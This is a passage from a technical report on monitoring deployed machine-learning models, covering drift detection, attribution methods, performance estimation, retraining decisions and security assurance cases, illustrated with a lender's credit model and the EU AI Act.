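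Suppose a fault adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the lender's three features. The average absolute contributions rise from 2.4 to 3.4 for utilisation, from 1.6 to 2.3 for income and from 0.8 to 1.1 for years at address. The order of the features stays the same, so overlap and rank agreement are both 100%, and the lender still approves half of applicants. But a quarter of applicants get the opposite of the decision they would have received based on their true values. A test that compares the full distributions of the contributions would easily detect the change in a large batch, provided it is sensitive to their spread as well as their average.

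In the experiments with a missing group, Mougan Navarro found that a ranking-based score correlated with the group's share at only 0.37 for logistic regression and 0.81 for boosted trees. The full attributions correlated with it at 0.98 for both models.

### Unequal harm in the COMPAS test

In another test, *FMMO* added noise to age and race in the COMPAS data and measured errors separately for a protected and a privileged group. A false positive here is a person the model wrongly predicts will reoffend.

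| Group | False positive rate, no noise | Weak noise | Strong noise | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% | 44.50% | 70.39% | 63.93% | 59.78% |
| Privileged | 10.17% | 13.23% | 36.17% | 67.98% | 63.63% |

Age was not among the top five features by SHAP value before or after the change, so an auditor who looked only at that list would have seen no sign of the problem. The researchers emphasise that the protected group's rate rose by more, 32.55 percentage points against 26. The privileged group fared worse in relative terms, since its rate more than tripled while the protected group's almost doubled. The gap between the two groups grew from 28 points to 34.

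A simpler monitor would probably have detected this without any labels. Accuracy fell by only about four points because the model also missed fewer people who did reoffend. It therefore classified far more people as likely to reoffend. If half of the protected group reoffended, the share of the group classified this way must have risen by about 28 points. An operator could see that rise by counting predictions in each group, if it is allowed to record group membership.

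### Alerts without a control

*FMMO* recommends an audit if any of its monitors detects a change. Besides the SHAP rankings, the monitors include a test on the inputs, an estimate of performance, and the top features of a decision tree fitted to imitate the model. All 22 combinations of data, noise and model triggered an alert, including the one on German credit where the AUC did not change.

The imitation tree appears particularly sensitive. For the random forest on household spending, Gaussian noise left the AUC at 0.870 but reduced the overlap between the tree's top five features to 25%. The researchers report that requiring only 70% agreement would still have raised alerts. This is unsurprising, because replacing one feature in a list of five reduces the overlap to 67%.

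Every test used data with drift, so a monitor that raised an alarm for every batch would have got the same results. The experiments therefore cannot show how well the framework distinguishes harmful changes from ordinary variation. The researchers acknowledge that they concentrated on detecting true cases and that false alarms need testing. Random splits of the unaltered test data, like those used to set a drift threshold, would give a first estimate of the false alarm rate.

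### Estimating performance from the model's confidence

One monitor in *FMMO*, confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), uses a model's probabilities to estimate how many of its decisions are wrong. If the model flags a payment with a 90% probability of fraud, CBPE counts 0.9 of a correct alarm and 0.1 of a false one. If the model passes a payment with a 10% probability of fraud, CBPE counts 0.1 of a missed fraud.

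Suppose five payments have fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the bank flags those above 0.5. The expected counts are 1.5 correct alarms, 0.5 false alarms, 0.5 missed frauds and 2.5 payments correctly passed. Estimated accuracy is therefore 4/5, or 80%, and estimated recall is 1.5/2, or 75%.

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) lists two assumptions of the method. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that 10% of the cases with a probability of 0.1 turn out positive, and there must be no concept drift. If fraudsters begin to imitate the last two payments, and the true probability for each rises from 0.1 to 0.4, expected recall falls to 58% and accuracy to 68%. CBPE's estimates stay at 75% and 80% because the model's probabilities have not changed.

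Rare outcomes make calibration harder. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing confidence-based methods do poorly on imbalanced medical data, and calibrates each class separately to correct this. Even a small calibration error can matter a great deal. If a bank's model gives 990,000 payments an average fraud probability of 0.5% when the true figure is 1%, estimated accuracy is only about half a percentage point too high, but estimated missed fraud is half the true amount.

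An alternative is to reweight old cases with known outcomes to resemble the new ones. Suppose the lender's decisions were wrong for 5% of applicants with long address histories and 15% of those with short ones. If the share with short histories rises from 20% to 50%, the expected error rate rises from 7% to 10%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this method assumes P(Y|X) has not changed, as do most ways to estimate performance without labels.

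When their assumptions hold, such estimates convert a shift into an expected number of errors, which tests on inputs and attributions do not. In *FMMO*, CBPE raised an alert on the community crime data when uniform noise cut the random forest's AUC from 0.902 to 0.811, and raised none on the household spending data when noise had almost no effect on performance.

### Combining the monitors

A practical system needs several monitors, because they respond to different changes.

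| Monitor | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, singly and together | Data faults and new kinds of cases | Pure concept drift |
| Scores and full attribution distributions | Input changes that affect the model's outputs | Pure concept drift, changes in unused features |
| Confidence-based estimate | Extra errors that input changes are likely to cause | Pure concept drift, errors from poor calibration |
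| Random sample with outcomes | Real changes in performance, including those from concept drift | Changes too small or too recent for the sample |

Input tests are the most likely to raise alarms about harmless changes. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes fraud data whose inputs shifted between periods although a random forest showed no significant loss of performance. A loose threshold has the opposite fault. Many financial firms use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into bins and compares the old share pᵢ in each bin with the new share qᵢ:

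$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

A common alarm threshold for the PSI is 0.2. If a normally distributed feature keeps its spread and its mean moves by d standard deviations, the PSI is about d². The rise of 0.3 standard deviations in average income in the lender's data gives a PSI of only 0.09. The mean would have to move by about 0.45 standard deviations to raise an alarm.

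Using more monitors produces more false alarms. Four independent monitors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would trigger an audit for 19% of batches without drift. The operator can lower each monitor's rate to about 1.3%, which keeps the combined rate near 5%, or choose a response based on which monitors raise an alarm. If only the inputs have changed, the operator can check for a data fault. A change in the attributions with a stable performance estimate suggests a new mix of applicants, while a falling estimate is a reason to collect outcomes sooner. If only the labelled sample shows a problem, concept drift is the likely cause.

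### How many outcomes to collect

The lender needs outcomes for about 250 loans near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the default rate from 10% to 15%, with a 5% false alarm rate. The bank where fraudsters copied genuine payments needs to check about 1,700 unflagged payments for the same reliability, because the share of fraud among unflagged payments rises only from 0.5% to 1%. It should choose the payments at random, since complaints reveal only the fraud that customers notice.

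A bank can telephone customers within days, but a lender has to wait for defaults and can only watch for early signs in the meantime. Suppose 40% of borrowers who eventually default miss a payment in the first three months, and no one else does. If early missed payments rise from 4% to 6% of loans, the default rate will probably rise from 10% to 15%. Solozobov points out that such estimates fail if the timing changes, for example if borrowers in trouble start missing their first payment later.

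Statistical models can reduce the number of labels needed, but they require further assumptions. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) estimates a classifier's performance from as few as ten labels by modelling how its scores are distributed within each class. Under pure concept drift, though, the distribution of unlabelled scores stays the same, so all the evidence of a change would have to come from the ten labelled cases.

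The other monitors remain useful even when outcomes are known. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that detectors based on a model's errors raise alarms when only the inputs have changed, and proposes separate measures of change in P(X) and in P(Y|X). Errors can also stay the same when the inputs change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a case in which the average input and average outcome shift together along the line that relates them, so a test based on prediction errors does not detect the shift.

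How often the lender should check outcomes depends on the cost of waiting. Solozobov suggests intervals of less than 30 days, but he derived that from a rate he chose for how quickly evidence goes out of date. The lender can base the interval on its own losses instead. With 40 applications a day, the undetected rise in defaults costs it about £2,800 a week, so a sample that reveals the drift ten weeks sooner is worth about £28,000.

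## Tracing a drop in performance to its causes and retraining the model

When an alarm shows that its data or results have changed, the lender should find the cause before deciding how to respond, because retraining the model is often a mistake. For example, if a software update makes the credit bureau send utilisation as a percentage instead of a fraction, a model retrained on those records will fail as soon as the bureau corrects the error. The lender should first rule out data faults, then find out which features and applicants account for the change. If it still can't tell whether the change does harm, it should collect data on more loan outcomes before choosing whether to adjust the model, retrain it or take it out of service.

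### Data faults and false alarms

Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described sharp drops in performance when data were missing, incomplete or corrupted. One recalled a bug that made data from one region arrive more sporadically than usual. The engineers worried surprisingly little about slow, natural drift.

The lender can find many such faults quickly by running a stored set of old applications through its current software. If the scores differ from those on record, the software or the model version has changed. The lender can also recompute a few recent records from the bureau's raw files and count the missing values from each supplier.

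The alarm may also be false. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the population stability index often raised false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 cases. A lender with small batches should therefore repeat the test on more data before doing anything expensive.

While engineers look for a fault, they often add a simple rule around the model instead of retraining it, according to *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). The lender might send every application with a missing utilisation figure to staff. This keeps the system running, but such rules accumulate, and each needs an owner who will remove it later.

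### Attributing errors to shifted features

If the data are sound, the next task is to find the features that matter. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, estimate how much each shifted feature has added to a model's errors, without any new outcomes. They call the method explanatory performance estimation (XPE). It first pairs new cases with old ones so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport. Each new case x then borrows the known outcome y′ of its old partner x′. For every subset K of the features, the method computes

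$$v(K) = L\bigl(f(x_K,\, x'_{\text{rest}}),\, y'\bigr)$$

where L is the loss. The features in K keep their new values and the rest go back to the partner's values. Putting v into the Shapley formula divides the change in loss between x′ and x among the features.

Suppose an old applicant with the values (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) scored +0.2, got a loan and repaid it. The new partner has the values (0.45, 0.8, 0.4) and scores −1.1, so the lender refuses. If the new partner would also have repaid, the refusal is an error with a loss of 1. Changing only income would lower the old applicant's score to +0.1, and the lender would still correctly approve the loan. Changing only utilisation would lower the score to −1.0 and lead to a refusal. Utilisation therefore accounts for the whole loss.

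The borrowed outcome is right only if the shift does not change outcomes. A dirty camera lens does not change what is in front of the camera, but if an applicant really has borrowed twice as much, default becomes more likely. Decker and colleagues prove that if the outcome probabilities of matched cases differ by at most ε and no loss is larger than 1, the estimated average loss is off by at most 2ε. For an error rate, where each loss is 0 or 1, the same argument gives a tighter limit of ε.

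To test the attributions, the researchers simulated camera faults, so they had every image before and after the fault. They restored groups of pixels to their original values and checked whether the loss recovered most for the groups with the highest attributions. Across four image datasets and eight kinds of fault, the correlation between attribution and recovery was between 0.25 and 0.82. It never exceeded 0.32 for two simpler methods that resemble current monitoring practice, one using the difference between partners' Shapley values and the other using the Shapley values of the drifted features. A large change in a feature's attribution is thus poor evidence that the feature is causing errors.

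A harsher test removed the top 5% of pixels from each image and retrained the model. After retraining, 20% to 48% of the performance loss remained on three of the datasets, but 96% remained on chest X-rays.

The results were weak on tabular data, the kind that matters most to a lender. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared the column's attribution with the true change in loss. In seven of eight tests the correlation was 0.12 or less. The two simpler methods did even worse, but correlations this low would not reliably show a lender which data supplier caused a problem.

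### Attributing a change in decisions to subgroups

Sometimes the lender first wants to know why it now approves fewer people. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the make-up of the population. The method works on decision trees, whose splits already divide people into interpretable subgroups.

Suppose the lender uses a small decision tree that first splits applicants by the length of their address history. It approves those with short histories if their utilisation is low, and those with long histories if their income is high enough.

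| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants with short histories | 20% | 50% |
| Share of these with low utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Share of long-history applicants with enough income | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate | 56% | 45% |

To divide the fall of 11 percentage points, ShapShift changes the shares one at a time, in every order. The income share has not changed, so it contributes nothing. That leaves two orders to average:

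| Order of changes | Effect of more short histories | Effect of less low utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Histories first | −6 | −5 |
| Utilisation first | −9 | −2 |
| Average | −7.5 | −3.5 |

In general, if S is the set of splits that already have their new shares, the tree's average prediction is

$$\hat\mu_S = \sum_{\ell} f(\ell) \prod_{b \in \text{path}(\ell)} p_S(b)$$

Here f(ℓ) is the prediction at leaf ℓ, and p_S(b) is the share of cases at a split that take branch b, using the new share if the split is in S and the old share otherwise. For each split, the Shapley formula then averages the change in this quantity when that split is added to S.

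Bewley and colleagues use shares within a subgroup because an analyst can change one without changing the others. Leaf shares must add up to 100%, so changing one forces an arbitrary change in at least one other. In one of their examples, an analysis based on leaf shares assigned a positive contribution to a group whose share had stayed at 25%.

For an ensemble, the method analyses the trees one by one. A single tree no longer determines the prediction, so the ensemble's average output within each leaf can change as well. ShapShift treats the change in these leaf averages as one more factor and reports how much of the total it accounts for:

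$$\text{PercentUnexplained} = 100 \times \frac{|\phi_{\text{leaf means}}|}{|\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}|}$$

It keeps the tree with the lowest figure. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast masses were malignant, the figures ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%. The best tree traced most of a 25-point fall in predicted malignancy to a larger share of cases with low values on one feature of the cell nuclei. A doctor would still have to find out whether the tumours were different or the clinic had changed whom it tested.

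For a neural network, the researchers grow a substitute tree that imitates it. For a diabetes model, a conventional substitute tree left 73% of the change unexplained, while one grown to keep the leaf averages stable left 8.1% unexplained.

On 250 shifts between US states and years, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. However, the researchers trained each model on both populations, so the tests do not show how well the method works for a deployed model that was not trained on the new population. They also report median correlations above 0.998 between the attributions and the effect of reweighting the data to change one share at a time. For tree models, a high correlation is unsurprising because that effect is a term in the Shapley average.

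ShapShift explains predictions and not errors. The fall in approvals from 56% to 45% may be exactly right if the new applicants are riskier.

### Attributing rising uncertainty

Another sign of trouble is that the training data contained too few cases like those the model now receives. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, train many copies of a model on random resamples of its training data and treat a prediction as uncertain where the copies disagree. They combine this disagreement with the model's typical error to get a range for each prediction. They then train a second model to predict the uncertainty from the input features, and use its Shapley values to show which features contribute to that uncertainty.

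They tried this on a neural network that predicts house prices, shifting the living area, the basement area and a column of random noise by five standard deviations each. Two standard drift tests flagged all three features, whereas the Shapley values gave weight to the two areas and little to the noise. An operator wants to distinguish shifts that matter to the model from those that don't, as the Shapley values did here, but few real shifts are as large as five standard deviations.

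The uncertainty measure tracked the model's true error more closely than four alternatives for five of six model types, tested on eight small and medium-sized datasets. The exception was random forests, where its average deviation was 0.74, compared with 0.50 for a standard test on the inputs. Like explanatory performance estimation, the method uses no new outcomes, so it cannot detect pure concept drift.

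### Separating harmless from harmful change

The lender eventually needs outcomes to find out whether a change does harm. In the earlier example, a shift from applicants with long address histories to those with short ones raised the expected error rate from 7% to 10%. If a random sample of outcomes has an error rate of 13%, the new mix of applicants accounts for three of the six extra percentage points. The other three come from higher error rates within the groups, which may be due to concept drift.

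*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the drop this way without using fixed groups. It compares outcomes only for the kinds of cases that occur in both periods, and attributes the rest of the drop to kinds that have become more or less common. If many new applicants have no counterpart in the old data, the lender has to collect new outcomes to learn how such people repay.

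*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that helps to choose which cases to label. It pairs each month's cases with the previous month's, back to cases with known outcomes. If the old cases linked to a new case had conflicting outcomes, the estimate for the new case is uncertain and labelling it is most useful. In synthetic tests, this strategy needed 10 to 15 rounds of labelling to keep the uncertainty below a set limit, compared with 19 to 35 for two other strategies, though each round still labelled half of the batch.

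Another test used a network trained to classify gender from US yearbook portraits of 1930 to 1934. Its accuracy held until 1966 and then fell steeply, possibly because young men grew their hair. Only the chained method tracked the fall. This method assumes that similar cases in consecutive periods have similar outcomes. Its maximum error grows with every link, so a lender would occasionally need to restart from fresh outcomes. The lender also should not calculate its overall default rate from the selected cases alone, because they are the doubtful ones.

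### Adjusting, retraining or withdrawing the model

The remedy depends on the cause. After interest rates rose, the odds of default rose by the same factor at every score, so the model still ranked applicants correctly. The lender only had to recalibrate by updating the default probability attached to each score and raising the cut-off from 0 to about 0.67. If defaults had risen only among people with short address histories, the model's weights would have been wrong and the lender would have had to retrain it.

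*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues for minimising the combined cost of retraining and mistakes, instead of retraining whenever a detector finds a shift. With losses of £2,800 a week, a £30,000 retraining project pays for itself in about 11 weeks if it removes the whole loss. Retraining may not achieve that, because a credit model has to learn from loans old enough to have defaulted, and most of those date from before the change. If the errors are serious and cannot be fixed soon, the lender should withdraw the model and have staff make the decisions or use a simpler rule.

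Besides new robustness tests and alarm thresholds, a retrained model needs new reference attributions.

### Old explanations and the new model

An auditor or a customer may still hold explanations from before the update. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* measured how well such explanations fit a newer model, using the IEEE-CIS online payment data. It trained an isolation forest on the earliest 60% of the data and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 transactions each. An isolation forest splits the data at random, without using fraud labels, and gives a high score to any payment that a few splits can separate from the others. The explanations attribute the score to the features used in those splits.

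To test an explanation, the study replaced a payment's five most important features with their median values in the training data and measured how much the anomaly score changed. A larger change means the explanation identified features the model uses. For the original model, the change was 3.5% in the first window and 3.2% in the last. The ranking of features stayed similar from one window to the next, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83.

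The study then retrained the model on all the data up to each window. Replacing the features named in the old explanations changed the new model's score by about 2.7% to 3.0%, or 72% to 77% of the change from replacing the features named in the new model's own explanations. Replacing five random features changed the score by only about 0.2%. The old explanations were therefore still informative but noticeably less accurate than the new ones, and the gap did not widen over the four windows. Even the new explanations accounted for little of the score, because the model relied on more than 200 of its 376 features.

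Anyone who must give reasons for a current decision should compute them from the current model. The size of the gap may differ elsewhere, since the study used one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method.

### A large loss without detected concept drift

In the same study, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 45–49% between the first and last windows, although the tests for concept drift found none. A lower fraud rate explains only part of the drop. Random scores would give an area equal to the fraud rate, which fell by about 13%, from 4.32% to 3.75%.

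The models retrained on later windows, including the last, declined about as much as the original, and retraining improved the area by at most 8.8%. The study attributes the loss to the change in inputs, but if the original model had merely been out of date, a model trained on the last window should have done much better there. More probably, fraud in the later windows stood out less from genuine payments, which would hurt any detector that looks only for unusual cases. A bank in this position would gain more from a model that learns from fraud labels than from retraining the same kind of detector.

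The tests may also have missed some concept drift. One checked whether knowing the fraud labels helped a classifier tell old payments from new ones. Only 3% to 4% of payments were fraudulent, so even a large change in fraud would barely have affected the classifier's accuracy. The other tracked the ordinary AUC of a random forest, which can stay steady while precision falls. A fraud detector can therefore lose nearly half of its performance on the measure that matters without the tests detecting drift.

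### Advice that goes out of date

Drift is a particular problem for counterfactual explanations that tell people how to get a different decision. The lender could have advised the refused applicant with a utilisation of 0.8 to lower it to 0.47, which brings the score to the cut-off of 0. If the lender then raises the cut-off to 0.67, an applicant who follows the advice will be refused again, because approval now requires a utilisation of about 0.24.

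In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) measured how often counterfactuals still work after a model learns from new data. They generated counterfactuals with a method designed to withstand changes to the model, then updated the model on 2,000 further cases. On synthetic data where the boundary between the classes rotated slowly, only 29% of the counterfactuals still worked for a logistic regression and 35% for a decision tree. On another synthetic dataset with milder drift, at least 99% still worked.

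The researchers repair a counterfactual x′ in small steps as the model changes:

$$x' \leftarrow x' + \alpha\,\frac{2\hat u + \hat r}{\|2\hat u + \hat r\|}$$

The step size α is 0.05. The direction û points towards recent cases that got the desired decision, or towards a higher probability of that decision. The direction r̂ points back to the person's original values, to avoid suggesting larger changes than necessary. Repaired counterfactuals worked in 95% to 100% of cases. Looking up the nearest recent case with the desired decision worked every time, took a fraction of the computing time and required smaller changes, but its suggestions were usually less typical of people who got that decision.

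Neither approach helps an applicant who has already spent six months paying down a credit card on the lender's advice. The lender could instead put an expiry date on its advice and honour it until then, which would mean approving some loans that the new model would reject.

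## What evidence from internals can support in a security assurance case

An assurance case justifies relying on a system. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. Engineers write assurance cases for railways, aircraft and medical devices, and a lender can write one for a credit model. The argument is the easiest part to neglect. If 1,000 attacks on the model all fail, the lender has evidence that it resists those attacks, but needs an argument to extend that claim to attacks nobody has tried.

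### A claim about one feature

Suppose the lender wants to claim that no refused applicant can get approved by lowering their recorded utilisation by 0.4 or less. The weights show that this is false. Lowering utilisation by 0.4 adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points, so anyone with a score between −1.2 and 0 can reverse the refusal. That group includes the applicant who moved part of a card balance and, if the features are normally distributed, makes up about a quarter of refused applicants.

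Almost any model that relies on the feature will fail such a claim, because some applicants score just below the cut-off. The lender can fix this by approving an application automatically only if the score is at least 1.2. If the score is between 0 and 1.2, as it is for about one applicant in eight, staff first check the applicant's balances with other lenders. The new claim is that nobody with a true score below 0 can get automatic approval by understating utilisation by 0.4 or less. This holds because such an applicant gains at most 1.2 points, so the reported score stays below 1.2.

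The proof covers only the arithmetic. The lender also has to show that applicants cannot hide more debt than the bound allows, that the balance checks work, and that the live system runs the model the assessor examined. Fraud investigations can provide evidence of how much debt applicants can hide, which no analysis of the model will reveal. Test applications can probe the balance checks, and a digital fingerprint of the model file can confirm the version.

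For a more complex model, the evidence for the same claim could take several forms.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No tree splits on utilisation or anything computed from it | Proof for every applicant, whatever the bound |
| A solver searches all possible inputs and finds no successful change within the bound | Proof for every applicant within the bound |
| A solver finds no successful change for 299 randomly chosen refused applicants | 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such applicants could succeed |
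| Skilled attackers who know the model fail | Greater confidence, by an amount nobody can calculate |
| Utilisation has a low average attribution | A reason to test other features first |
| One applicant's attributions | An illustration of how the model reached one score |

Attributions are weak evidence here because changing a feature with an attribution of 0 can still reverse a refusal, as in the earlier example of an applicant with average utilisation.

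A proof that covers every possible applicant remains valid when the mix of applicants changes, provided the model stays the same. The estimate from 299 applicants can't be relied on after such a change, because next year's applicants may be closer to the cut-off. Concept drift can make the lender's approvals unsound even if the claim about manipulation remains true.

### Explanations that depend on the analyst's choices

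Attributions may still appear in an assurance case, for example to support a claim that the model relies on acceptable features. They depend on choices that the analyst has to state, such as the baseline, which is the case or group of cases used for comparison. The refused applicant's utilisation of 0.8 contributes −2.4 to the score when the baseline is the average applicant and +0.6 when it is someone whose utilisation is 1.0, and both figures are correct.

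Sarpong and Commey cite research in which two common baselines, zero and the average input, could give attributions with opposite signs for most features of the same case. They consider this a fault only if the analyst doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of reasonable properties, so better software will not end the disagreement between methods.

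When two explanation methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat missing features, and then measuring sampling error. The disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks. For an assurance case, the lender should also choose the method before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the most flattering explanation to report.

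### Explanations that change when the output does not

A tiny change to the input can completely change an explanation. Suppose a fraud score is twice the larger of two risk signals, a and b. When a is 1.00 and b is 0.99, the score is 2.00 and its gradient is (2, 0), so a gradient-based explanation gives all the credit to a. If the two values swap, the score is still 2.00, but the gradient is (0, 2) and all the credit goes to b. Shapley values with a baseline of 0 barely change, going from 1.01 for a and 0.99 for b to 0.99 for a and 1.01 for b.

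Many neural networks behave like this example because they consist of linear pieces that meet at kinks, where the gradient changes abruptly while the output stays continuous. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that exploit these kinks to change a heat map while leaving the prediction almost the same. Averaging the explanation over slightly altered inputs reduces the problem, but the averaged explanation then describes those inputs as well as the original case.

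Good predictions do not guarantee stable explanations. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) trained three models to predict malnutrition in Madagascar, all with AUCs above 0.99. They added small random changes to 30 test cases and scored the stability of the explanations from 0 to 1. SHAP scored 0.90 for a random forest and 0.98 for boosted trees, while LIME scored 0.70 and 0.66.

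The 0.98 is less reassuring than it looks because the SHAP software returned zero for every feature in some cases, and explanations that are always all zeros are perfectly stable. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the zeros as a sign of an overconfident model. But Shapley values must add up to the model's output minus its average output, so a numerical fault is more likely unless the output happened to be close to the average. The dataset also had only 253 records.

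### Explanations based on impossible records

Some of the altered copies that LIME creates could never occur in reality. In a record of network traffic, for example, the average packet length cannot exceed the maximum, and a connection that does not use TCP cannot have TCP flags. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compares standard LIME with a version that repairs the altered records before querying the model, using four datasets and three types of intrusion detection model.

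The experiment ran each version repeatedly and measured how much the top features overlapped between runs. In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME chose the same top features every time, scoring a perfect 1. The repaired version scored between 0.39 and 0.86 in those six, with a mean of 0.575. Perfect repeatability was therefore a poor sign that the explanation was reliable. The repaired version also drew its samples differently, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the repairs.

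El-Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the output changed most when they replaced the features that had the highest attributions. The correlation between attribution and effect changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. For neural networks, the average correlation fell from 0.28 with standard LIME to −0.07 with the repaired version. But the test replaces features with their mean values, which can create impossible records, so the lower correlation is not clear evidence that the repaired explanations are worse.

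The same study applied similar controls to SHAP and two gradient-based methods. The mean rank correlation between explanations from different methods and models rose from 0.217 to 0.366, which is still weak. The study did not test attackers who adapt to the repairs or target the explanations. It also did not include all the settings needed to repeat the experiment exactly.

The theoretical result is easier to generalise. An explanation method that queries only valid records gives the same explanation for two models that respond identically to those queries, but a method that also queries invalid records can give different explanations for two models that treat all real traffic identically.

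### Explanations that conceal a feature

A developer can build a model so that explanations computed by querying it hide a feature it uses. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence that multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They tested it on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, with models that concealed their use of race, and rated how well it was concealed on a scale from 0 to 1.

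SHAP began to miss the hidden feature at a quality of about 0.5, and LIME failed abruptly above about 0.75. The combined method kept an accuracy above 0.8 until about 0.75 and then declined more gradually, but nobody built a model specifically to deceive it. Because the method multiplies the SHAP and LIME values, the product is zero if either value is zero, so a developer may need to deceive only one of them. Multiplication also loses the direction of the effect, because two negative values give a positive product. Chauhan and colleagues left tests on ordinary models, where the method has to give useful explanations, for future work.

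### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that anyone who relies on attributions should report. The table applies them to the lender's score.

| What to report | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Model, training data and the output explained | The linear score before the cut-off, with a description of the training loans |
| Features, grouping and display | Three separate standardised features, with signed contributions |
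| Baseline | The average applicant in the development data |
| Meaning of a missing feature | Interventional: values drawn independently of the known features |
| Path or sampling method | All eight subsets of the features |
| Mathematical properties | Contributions sum to the score minus the average score |
| Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Contributions change when random weights replace the trained ones |
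| Faithfulness and stability | Predicted and actual effects match, and raising utilisation by 0.01 changes its contribution by −0.03 |
| Known failure modes | Contributions do not measure how easily an applicant can change a feature |

The sanity check is useful for neural networks because some heat maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's parameters. Such a map cannot be evidence of what the network has learned. Passing the check is only weak support for an explanation, though, and the checklist sets no minimum score for any item. A complete checklist lets someone else repeat and criticise an explanation, but the lender still has to argue that the explanation supports its claim.

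### Where direct access to the parameters helps

Access to the parameters removes some of these problems. If the model is made of decision trees, an assessor can calculate SHAP values exactly, without sampling error. The assessor can also list every feature the trees split on, so a developer cannot hide the use of a feature behind misleading answers to queries. The parameters of a large neural network also contain any concealed behaviour, but the assessor may not be able to find it. In that case, changing the suspect feature in realistic records and checking whether the decision changes is a better test than reading another explanation.

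An analyst with access to a network's parameters still has to choose a baseline, and the network still has kinks. El-Mahmoud and colleagues point out that impossible records also remain a problem with direct access. Integrated Gradients, a close relative of the Expected Gradients method used on the chest X-rays, evaluates the model at small steps between a baseline and the case it explains. If one is a TCP record and the other uses a different protocol, the method would evaluate impossible records that are half one protocol and half the other.

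Access to a model's parameters does not show why a feature predicts the outcome. An assessor who confirms that a credit model has no input for sex still has to test whether other inputs act as a substitute for it.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

An owner may object that giving assessors the model's parameters makes attacks easier. This risk is real, because an attacker could use the weights and gradients to find small input changes that would reverse a decision.

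Detailed explanations can leak the same information. If the lender tells the refused applicant that a standardised utilisation of 0.8 contributed −2.4, the applicant can divide −2.4 by 0.8 to recover the weight of −3. A general reason, such as "your card balances are high", reveals much less.

Secrecy is weak protection, since attackers can recover a simple formula through queries or build a substitute for a complex model. A former employee may know the weights, or a vendor may sell the same model to many lenders. Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. But a credit model has no key to replace after a leak, so the lender would have to change the model or its checks. This is another reason to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

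The lender should test the model as if the attacker had its parameters, but still keep them private. Secrecy can make an attack harder, especially if the lender limits repeat applications, but the assurance case should not depend on it.

With "de facto white-box" access, the parameters stay on the owner's servers, where the owner can log what assessors do. The public could then see the claim, the threat model and a summary of the evidence, while only the assessors see the parameters. The public would have to rely on the assessors' competence and independence, so the summary should name the assessors and the model version they examined.

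European law provides for limited access of this kind. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act's "high-risk" category includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals but excludes those that detect financial fraud. Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, notified bodies, which certify products, can get access to a trained model and its parameters if they give reasons for the request and have first exhausted all other reasonable means of checking the system. A claim about every possible input may well meet the second condition, since a finite number of outside tests cannot prove it. But this route matters more for scan-reading software sold as a medical device than for a credit model, which the provider normally assesses itself.

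*Article 74* allows market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to inspect source code under similar conditions and requires them to keep what they learn confidential. Source code alone may not be enough, because a model's parameters are usually in a separate file.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also allows the Commission's AI Office to order access to the systems it supervises and to appoint independent auditors. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists these as systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company and systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. These powers could therefore apply to a large platform's content filter, but generally not to a bank's credit-scoring system.

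### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 15 is one of three articles in the EU AI Act that bear directly on robustness, explanation and drift. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial inputs. The article sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no test, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

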